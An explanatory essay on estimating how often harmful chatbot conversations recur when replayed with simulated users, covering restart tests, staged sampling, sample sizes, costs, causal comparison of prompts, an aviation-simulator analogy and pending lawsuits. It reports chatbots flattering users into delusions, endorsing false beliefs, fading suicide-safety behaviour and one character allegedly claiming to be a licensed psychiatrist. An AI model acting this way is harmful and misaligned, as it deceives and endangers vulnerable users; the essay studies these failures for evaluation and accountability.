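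When some conversations stop early, the right estimate depends on why they stopped. Suppose an investigator starts 100 conversations. In the first 50 exchanges, 10 go wrong, and then 30 others end without harm. Of the remaining 60, 12 go wrong in the next 50 exchanges. Counting directly gives a trajectory rate of 22%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is $1-0.90\times0.80=28\%$, on the assumption that the 30 that ended would have faced the same risk as those that continued. If those 30 ended because the budget ran out, 28% is the better estimate. If they ended because the chatbot had persuaded the simulated users to go to bed, the answer is 22%, because leaving is part of how the user behaves and the 28% would apply only if nobody could close the chat.

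In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to nine models that had first answered a factual question correctly. A script then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by appealing to experts or to the user's feelings. Models were much more likely to give in right after an abrupt change between one user message and the next. The risk was lower when the total change over the conversation was large, which the researchers attributed to the models adapting. Another possible reason is that models with a firm grasp of the answer last longer, and so see more changes between messages.

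The researchers also used their estimates to warn of failures. In held-out test conversations, the alarm went off before the failure in 76% of those that failed and at some point in 19% of those that did not. Some conversations were therefore recognisably riskier than others before anything had gone wrong, which is when the shortcut misleads.

Protective behaviour can also fade over a conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a model became less likely to encourage users to contact a specific resource as the conversation went on. The paper's statistical analysis assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every turn, so it could not have detected a sudden drop.

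None of these studies comes near 300 exchanges. Their results are good evidence that the hazard is not constant, but not of how it changes by the third day of a conversation.

A falling hazard also doesn't necessarily mean that conversations are becoming safer. In the example where 10% of conversations carry all the risk, the hazard among conversations that are still harmless falls from 0.5% at the first reply to less than 0.05% at the 50th, only because most of the risky conversations have already turned harmful and dropped out of the count.

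Researchers who study how long AI agents can work without failing have faced this problem. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Hamilton (2026) then fitted curves that let this chance rise or fall, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that it probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data from different tasks can't establish this, because a mixture of hard and easy tasks would produce the same curve even if the chance of failure in each task never changed. It proposes running the same task repeatedly instead.

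An investigator can do the same with conversations. If every starting point carries the same risk, about 78% of the runs from each will end in harm. If a tenth of the starting points carry all the risk, nearly all of 20 runs from one of these will end in harm, and none of 20 runs from any other will. The starting points may also be equally risky, with one chance reply in the first few exchanges determining which conversations become dangerous. Then about 10% of the runs from every starting point will end in harm, and the investigator has to start again from later points to see what made the difference.

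### The restart test

A *restart test* takes one recorded conversation, cuts it at several points, and runs many complete continuations from each. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses this idea on a much smaller scale. It samples alternative continuations from successive words or word pieces in a single text and looks for places where the likely final answer suddenly changes.

Suppose a recorded conversation of 400 messages ended in harm. The investigator restarts it from the beginning and after messages 60, 120 and 180, all before the harmful outcome occurred. From each point, the original model and one simulated user produce 50 continuations up to message 400. The results are invented. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

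| Restarted after message | Harmful continuations, out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10% |
| 60 | 3 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| 120 | 21 | 42% | 29% to 56% |
| 180 | 44 | 88% | 76% to 94% |

The rate appears to triple over the first 60 messages, but the difference between one case and three could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 2% and 6%, the investigator would need about 370 continuations from each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chance does not plausibly explain the rise of 36 percentage points between messages 60 and 120 (95% interval roughly 21 to 51) or the rise of 46 points between messages 120 and 180 (roughly 30 to 62).

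The test therefore suggests that the risk rose after message 60. It doesn't show that any one message was responsible, since the risk may have grown a little with each. Restarting after messages 75, 90 and 105 would narrow the search. The investigator could then change a single reply and compare the continuations with and without the change.

Weilnhammer and colleagues did the last part of this with 482 of their simulated conversations. In each, they found the first reply that their grader had scored 7 or higher out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a calmer version, and continued both the changed and the unchanged conversation. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the calmer version. The difference was modest, about 0.4 points on average, but it lasted for all five exchanges they tested. Replacing one reply seldom changed a conversation's overall course.

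They also tried replacing the user's message just before the concerning reply with a calmer one. They had the chatbot answer both versions, which accounts for the selection effect seen in *DelusionEval*. Replies to the calmer message were still much less concerning than replies to the original.

A restart is valid only if the continuation begins in the same state as the original. *RESCUE* (2026), a similar test for robots, saves the complete state of the robot and its software at intervals, runs several branches from each saved state, and requires that a restored state reproduce the original experiment. A chatbot's state is easier to restore because it is mostly text, plus any memory or tool results. A simulated user may also have a state to restore. If it keeps private notes about its plans or mood, the investigator has to restore those notes or write them for the recorded history, and writing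 them adds another guess about the person.

The 88% and the 2% in the table answer different questions. The 88% is the chance of harm for a conversation that has already gone through those particular 180 messages. The 2% is an average over everything that could happen from the beginning, and in most of those conversations nothing like message 180 ever appears. Let $p_t$ be the chance of eventual harm after $t$ messages. In a fresh conversation nobody knows which history will occur, and the average of the later chances must equal the chance at the start:

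$$p_0=E[p_{180}].$$

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation token by token. The relation also limits how common dangerous histories can be. If $p_0$ is 2%, no more than $0.02/0.88$, or about 2.3%, of fresh conversations can reach message 180 with a chance of harm of 88% or more. Otherwise those conversations alone would push the average above 2%.

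A rising curve is expected, because the investigator picked the log for its harmful ending and the chance has to reach 100% by the time the harm occurs. The useful information is where the curve rises and how steeply. A rate of 80% at the start points to the opening message or the model's general behaviour, while a jump between messages 60 and 120 points to something in that part of the conversation.

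### How many runs are enough, and how many people

An investigator who runs 60 conversations and sees no harm has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 60 runs are harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 harmless runs, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

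Small samples can miss rare harmful replies. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the most probable word at every step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. Some of that rise may come from the grader, because a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would flag 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. Still, a handful of samples could not have shown whether such rare replies exist.

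Another mistake is to count runs as though they were people. Suppose an investigator builds a stand-in for each of the 18 people in *DelusionEval* and runs each one 20 times, which makes 360 conversations. Runs with the same stand-in tend to turn out alike. If $m$ is the number of runs per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs with the same user, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

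$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\text{total runs}}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 360 runs give as much information as $360/10.5$, or about 34, independent runs. If 30% of the runs end in harm, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if all 360 runs were independent.

More runs with the same 18 users hardly help, because the total can never be equivalent to more than $18/0.5=36$ independent runs. Splitting the same 360 runs among 36 users would be equivalent to about 65. An investigator who wants to know about users in general should use the budget to include more people, even at only a few runs each.

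The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but high values are plausible. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of simulated user and chatbot three times, and the scores of two runs of the same combination had a correlation of 0.75. Part of that correlation comes from differences between the nine chatbots, so it may well be lower for one chatbot with different users.

A reported interval should also treat each conversation as one unit. Kirgis and colleagues calculated theirs from the variation between whole conversations, because the 20 replies in a conversation are not independent evidence. For some comparisons, the *DelusionEval* team repeatedly drew participants at random and then drew from each participant's conversations, which also allows for differences between people. With that method, the interval for the effect of longer reasoning on GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour ran from a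 drop of 5.5 points to a rise of 0.4.

Replaying a single case covers only one user. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the rate for that user's stand-in and starting point to within about three percentage points, but they provide no evidence about other users.

### Staged sampling for rare outcomes

Direct counting is impractical when the outcome is rare. If the trajectory rate is one in 1,000, an investigator who runs 3,000 conversations expects three harmful ones and has a 5% chance of seeing none. The relative error (the standard error divided by the rate) is about 58%.

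*Staged sampling*, which statisticians call multilevel splitting, breaks the rare outcome into steps that are each fairly common. It works as follows for the invented user with the flickering porch light, if the harmful outcome is that the chatbot encourages the user to confront the neighbour:

1. Start 1,000 conversations from the beginning. Stop each one when the chatbot first agrees that the light is a signal, or when the conversation ends without that. Suppose 100 get there.
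2. Draw 1,000 new starting points at random from those 100 saved conversations, using each about ten times. Continue each until the chatbot has endorsed the belief in three consecutive replies. Suppose 100 of these get there.
3. Draw 1,000 starting points from these 100 and continue to the end. Suppose the chatbot encourages a confrontation in 100.

The estimated rate is the product of the three shares, $0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes two versions of this method. The one used here has a set number of runs at each stage, while the other makes a fixed number of copies of every run that passes a stage.

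If each stage has $n$ independent runs and a chance of success $p_i$, the relative error of the product is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1-p_i}{n\,p_i}}=\sqrt{3\times\frac{0.9}{1000\times0.1}}\approx 16\%.$$

Direct sampling would need about 37,000 conversations to be as accurate. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains that the error is smallest when all the stages are equally likely.

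The method relies on assumptions that a chatbot conversation can easily violate. It assumes that every harmful conversation passes through the stages in order. If the chatbot sometimes encourages a confrontation without first endorsing the belief three times in a row, the estimate omits those cases and is too low. The grader must also recognise each stage reliably, because its errors affect every stage and multiply.

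The 16% relative error is also calculated as if all the saved conversations were equally likely to reach the next stage. Some will be much closer to it than others, and ten continuations of the same conversation resemble one another. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the relative error rises to roughly 24%. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse the case where the chance of reaching the next stage depends on where a run entered the current one. An investigator can detect the problem by checking how many of the original conversations have descendants in the last stage. If all 100 harmful endings come from two of them, the estimate is much less reliable than it looks.

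Choosing the stages takes some knowledge of how the harm develops. Yang and colleagues point out that knowing only whether a conversation ended in harm can't guide the search, because it doesn't show which unfinished conversations are getting closer to harm. A grader's score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the chatbot has endorsed the belief could guide it, though a poor guide makes the estimate noisier.

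Research on language models has mostly used other methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting to the numbers inside a model, because the original method is hard to apply to text, which changes in discrete jumps. Angell and colleagues make a model more harmful, sample from the altered version, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. For single replies, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Yang and colleagues used a related method to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion in two small models.

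These methods need access to the model's internals, which someone investigating ChatGPT from outside doesn't have. The weights would also be unreliable over a long conversation, because each is a product with one factor per token. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by a random 1% per token, the weights after 75,000 tokens will typically be off by a factor of about 15. Nobody seems to have published a staged estimate for a whole chatbot conversation with a simulated user. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

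### What a long conversation costs

Length limits all of these designs, because the model rereads the conversation before every reply and the cost grows roughly with the square of the length. Suppose a conversation has 300 exchanges of 500 tokens each. The finished text is only 150,000 tokens long, but in the course of one run the model reads about

$$500\times(1+2+\dots+300)=500\times\frac{300\times301}{2}\approx 22.6\text{ million tokens}.$$

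At one dollar per million tokens, that comes to about $23 per run, or about $68,000 for the 3,000 direct runs in the last example. If the simulated user is another language model, it has to read the conversation too, which roughly doubles the cost. A run of 150 exchanges costs about a quarter as much as one of 300.

Caching can greatly reduce this cost. The service stores its calculations for the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less to read that part again. Restart tests and staged sampling are well suited to caching because many of their continuations share the same opening.

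With the same 22.6 million tokens, an investigator could instead regenerate the last reply of the recorded conversation about 150 times. It makes sense to regenerate single replies first to find the interesting parts of the log, then do full runs from only a few starting points.

### Whether the rate means anything

A trajectory rate may well be an artefact of the simulated user. Replacing the simulated user can change the rate more than replacing the model does, and the simulated users don't represent any sample of real people. Cheng and colleagues write that their results are not an epidemiological estimate of risk in the real population. Weilnhammer and colleagues built their test to compare models, and warn against using it to predict what will happen to an individual user.

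The objection defeats a rate reported on its own. The claim "This chatbot leads 40% of vulnerable users into a delusion" has no support if the 40% comes from one suggestible simulated user. But the same number can correctly describe something narrower, which is how often this model reaches the outcome with this simulated user from this starting point, and another team can check it by repeating the runs.

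Comparisons are on firmer ground, because every model faces the same stand-in. If the stand-in gives in too easily, it does so with all of them. The errors don't always cancel, however. Suppose an investigator tests two models with two stand-ins and finds these trajectory rates:

| Stand-in | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts corrections easily | 10% | 15% |
| Argues with every correction | 50% | 35% |

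Model X is safer with the agreeable user and Model Y with the stubborn one. Model X is safer overall only if more than three quarters of real users accept corrections easily, and replays cannot measure that share. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar reversal, doing well with Hua's simulated users and badly with Spiral-Bench's.

If one model has a lower rate than another with every stand-in, its overall rate is also lower, whatever share of users each stand-in represents. This follows because the overall rate is $\sum_j v_jq_j$, where $v_j$ is the share of users who behave like stand-in $j$ and $q_j$ is the trajectory rate with that stand-in. This is another reason to use several stand-ins, though the conclusion covers only users who resemble one of them or a mixture of them.

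An extreme simulated user can also hide a real difference between models. With the probing patients, each of the three models Cheng and colleagues tested failed in about 88% of conversations, but DeepSeek-Chat failed after 3.64 rounds on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash after 6.25. When most runs end in harm, or hardly any do, measuring the time to failure or simulating a less extreme user will distinguish models better than the trajectory rate.

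The rate is therefore most useful when published with the conditions it depends on. For example, an investigator might replay a recorded conversation from the 20th exchange, with a limit of 300 exchanges, using four different stand-ins for the user. The report might then say that the original model reached the harmful outcome in 20% to 60% of runs, and its successor in 5% to 15%, depending on which stand-in played the user. If the successor's rate was lower with every stand-in, the investigator can call it safer for users like these without knowing which stand-in is closest to the real person.

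## What a replay result says about the original event

Replays measure how often a harmful course recurs, but a bereaved family or a court usually wants to know about one past conversation. How much they can learn about it from the rate depends on where in the conversation the harm recurs and in which models.

### Four patterns of recurrence

If the investigator has the original model, the same-model control showed no mismatch, and most runs from the opening message end in harm, bad luck is a poor explanation for the original conversation. The model was likely to reach a harmful outcome with any user who behaves like the stand-in, and the company could probably have found the problem by running similar conversations before release.

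Harm may instead recur only from late restart points, as in the invented restart test, where the rate rose from 2% at the start to 88% after message 180. By then the conversation had become dangerous. About half of those messages came from the chatbot, and the rates alone can't separate its contribution from the user's, so they can't settle a company lawyer's argument that the user steered the conversation there. They do support the narrower criticism that the chatbot seldom recovered once the conversation had reached that point.

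If harm seldom recurs from any point, the original harm may have been a rare chance outcome, the rebuilt service may lack something that mattered, or the stand-in may behave differently from the real user. The same-model control helps to distinguish these explanations because its prefixes contain the real user's messages. If the control shows a mismatch too large for chance, the rebuilt service must differ from the original, however good the stand-in is.

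Harm may also recur in other companies' models. In *DelusionEval*, every family of models showed substantial rates of the behaviours linked to delusions. This suggests the cause isn't specific to one company. It may be training methods that companies share, or the replayed history, which already contained another chatbot's endorsements. Similar results can also have different causes. The written reasoning of one open model, Qwen3.5-397B, often described these conversations as fiction or role-play. GPT-4o writes no such reasoning before it answers, so nobody can check whether it also treated them that way.

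A company isn't excused because its competitors' models have the same failing. A competitor's model that avoids the harm is stronger evidence against the company, because it shows that a safer design was possible. But the two models have to come from the same period, so GPT-5.4's low rates in 2026 don't show what OpenAI could have built by May 2025.

### Rare harms, and the step from a reply to an injury

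A system can be responsible for a harmful conversation even if replays rarely reproduce the harm. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations of a certain kind turns harmful, and people have 200,000 of them a month. About 20 will turn harmful every month. An investigator who replays one of those 20 from its first message 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no harm, even though the model did write its half of the original conversation. The rate is relevant to other questions, such as whether the company could have foreseen the harm. If someone doubts that the log is genuine, the company's own records are better evidence than a replay.

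Nor does a high rate show that the chatbot caused the person's injury. Let $H=1$ again mean that the conversation reaches the harmful outcome, and let $J$ be the injury. If the chatbot affects the injury only through $H$, then replacing the original system with a safer one changes the chance of injury by

$$\big[P(H=1\mid \text{original})-P(H=1\mid \text{safer})\big]\times\big[P(J\mid H=1)-P(J\mid H=0)\big],$$

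where the second bracket is the effect of the harmful conversation on this person, with everything else about them unchanged. A replay can estimate the first bracket. It gives no information about the second, because nobody in a replay can be injured. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as medical records, the timing of events and what the person told relatives. Someone who was already in a worsening manic episode might have ended up in hospital without the chatbot.

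The second step is easier to establish when the injury is a belief that the chatbot supplied. Brooks is very unlikely to have believed that chronoarithmics had broken encryption if ChatGPT had not said so. The step is harder to establish for a suicide, which usually has several contributing causes, and a chatbot's replies may be one of them.

### Changing one component

A single rate can't show which part of the system produced the harm, so the investigator runs the same conversation with two versions of the service that differ in one component. The investigator keeps the model version, the starting point and the stand-in the same, and mixes runs of the two versions in random order so that an unannounced change to the service can't affect only one of them. Suppose the original system prompt told the model to match the user's tone, and a revised prompt omits that instruction. The harmful outcome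 occurs in 12 of 40 runs with the original prompt and in 1 of 40 with the revised one.

The rates are 30% and 2.5%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% interval about 12 to 43). If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 670 experiments. The instruction therefore almost certainly raised the rate in these replays, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

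The same figures give a rough answer to a question closer to the original event. Given that a run with the original prompt ended in harm, how likely is it that the revised prompt would have prevented it? The estimate is at least

$$\frac{0.30-0.025}{0.30}\approx 92\%.$$

The estimate is a minimum because the revised prompt might also cause harm in a few runs that would have been harmless under the original. The 95% interval is wide, from about 39% to 99%, because it depends on a single harmful run in the second group. Two more harmful runs in that group would have lowered the estimate to 75%.

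This percentage isn't a share of the blame. If removing the chatbot's memory of other conversations also reduced the harmful runs from 12 to 1, the percentage for the memory would be 92% too. Most of the harm would then have needed both the prompt and the memory, so neither would be the only cause, and the company couldn't defend the prompt by pointing to the memory.

The comparison also shows only the combined effect of everything the investigator changed, even if a revision alters five instructions at once. Trying many revisions and reporting only the best one is misleading, because if 20 revisions have no effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. The result here would remain significant after correcting for 20 attempts, but a result of 8 harmful runs against 2 would not.

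Grader errors matter less than they do for a single rate, provided they are equally common in both groups. With sensitivity $a$, specificity $b$ and true rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$p_1-p_2=(a+b-1)(\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

so errors shrink the difference without creating one. At a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, an observed difference of 27.5 points implies a true one of about 35. But a revised prompt may also change the chatbot's style. If the grader misses more harm in drier prose, the revision will look safer than it is.

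*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) varies one component, the bot's sycophancy, in a purely mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs by Bayes's rule while talking to a bot. With more sycophancy, the user became over 99% certain of something false in more runs. This also happened in some runs where the bot was wrong but not sycophantic. The researchers chose the model's other values arbitrarily, within a plausible range, so the result shows that sycophancy can cause such spirals but doesn't measure how much it contributed to any real one.

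### The simulator trials after Flight 1549

Accident investigators have faced a similar problem. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The pilots ditched in the Hudson River, and everyone on board got out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then had to judge whether the pilots should have tried to reach an airport. Its 2010 report describes trials in which pilots attempted this in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse.

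The pilots made 20 attempts, starting from a point just before the loss of thrust. The Board discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the remaining 15, the pilot turned immediately and landed safely. Five of seven attempts succeeded on one LaGuardia runway, two of six on another, and one of two at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey.

But these pilots knew what was about to happen, while the real crew needed time to recognise the damage and decide what to do. To allow for this, one run included a 35-second delay before the turn, and the landing failed.

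The Board therefore did not treat 53% as the crew's chance of getting back. It wrote that the immediate turns did not reflect real-world considerations, cited the failed run with the delay, and concluded that ditching had offered the best chance of survival. It also noted that a direct return would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan. CBS News reported that the same trials showed an immediate return would have "barely" succeeded, and added that the captain could not have known this. The trials had no bearing on the cause of the accident, which the Board found to be the birds, according to the FAA's summary.

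One run is very little evidence by itself, because even if 95% of delayed returns succeeded, one in 20 would fail. The result is more convincing for an aircraft than it would be for a chatbot, because a gliding aircraft loses height predictably.

In another set of trials, pilots tried to touch down on water at 0.5 degrees below horizontal, the target angle used to certify the aircraft. In 11 of 12 valid runs, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 had come down at 3.4 degrees. Its steep touchdown was therefore typical of what pilots achieve, much as a harm that recurs in most replays is typical of the chatbot.

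The briefed pilots resemble a stand-in who knows how the conversation ended, so the Board's caution about them applies to replays too. In other respects, the pilots are a poor comparison for a chatbot user. Those in Toulouse had the same kind of training as the crew and followed the airline's checklist, whereas nobody can recruit an equivalent group for one distressed person. A chatbot can also talk its user into a belief, which an aircraft can't do to its pilot. The Board could ask whether the captain had decided well on the information he had, but much of Brooks's information came from ChatGPT, which kept assuring him that he was right, and adding a delay to a simulation doesn't reproduce that influence.

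### Replays in the chatbot lawsuits

No party seems to have offered or disputed a replay in the chatbot lawsuits of 2025 and 2026. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the original transcripts. In the case over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager, Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had classified 377 messages as self-harm content. Such counts describe what happened but don't measure how likely it was.

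A lawsuit that Pennsylvania filed in May 2026 against the chatbot company Character.AI comes closest to using a replay. According to Michigan Public, a state investigator told a character named "Emilie" about feeling sad and empty, and Emilie allegedly brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. The state also alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The investigator's conversation was new, not a rerun of anyone's log, so it tested how the service responds to a new user.

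The lawsuits are at an early stage. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California joined 12 ChatGPT cases, including Brooks's and the Raine family's, into one proceeding and barred motions about the exchange of evidence until the proceeding had a judge. Ten days later OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Futurism counted nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on that model. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 further complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

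Replays could become important as the cases proceed. eDiscovery Today (2026), a site about legal evidence, published a warning that plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a specific design flaw produced a particular output, because the systems are complex and probabilistic. Comparing replays that differ in only one component addresses that difficulty, at least for the chatbot's replies. The plaintiffs' petition to join the first eight cases argued that the cases involve the same version of ChatGPT, so one rebuilt setup might serve several of them. The plaintiffs would need OpenAI to provide the model or run it for them.

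### What a replay report should contain

A reader needs nine pieces of information to judge a replay. The example entries are for the invented comparison of two system prompts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the instruction to match the user's tone raise the rate of harm? |
| Model version | the dated version that the original user had, reached through the API, with the dates of the runs |
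| Missing conditions | memory of other conversations; safety filters |
| Starting points | after message 120 of 400, chosen before the first run |
| Source of user messages | a named model with a profile drawn from the first 120 messages |
| Number of runs | 40 with each prompt, all with one simulated user |
| Definition of harm | three consecutive replies that endorse the delusion |
| Grader error | sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98 for whole conversations, from 100 of each kind that clinicians had labelled |
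| Failed runs | three stopped by server errors and repeated; ten trial runs with an earlier profile, four of them harmful |

The missing conditions should include anything the investigator changed to protect privacy. *DelusionEval* replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, and acknowledges that these may have looked odd enough to reveal the test.

Investigators are most likely to leave out failed runs, and even a few can change the result considerably. The NTSB reported its five discarded attempts, so readers can calculate that the success rate for immediate turns would have been between 40%, if all five had missed the runway, and 65%, if all five had reached it.
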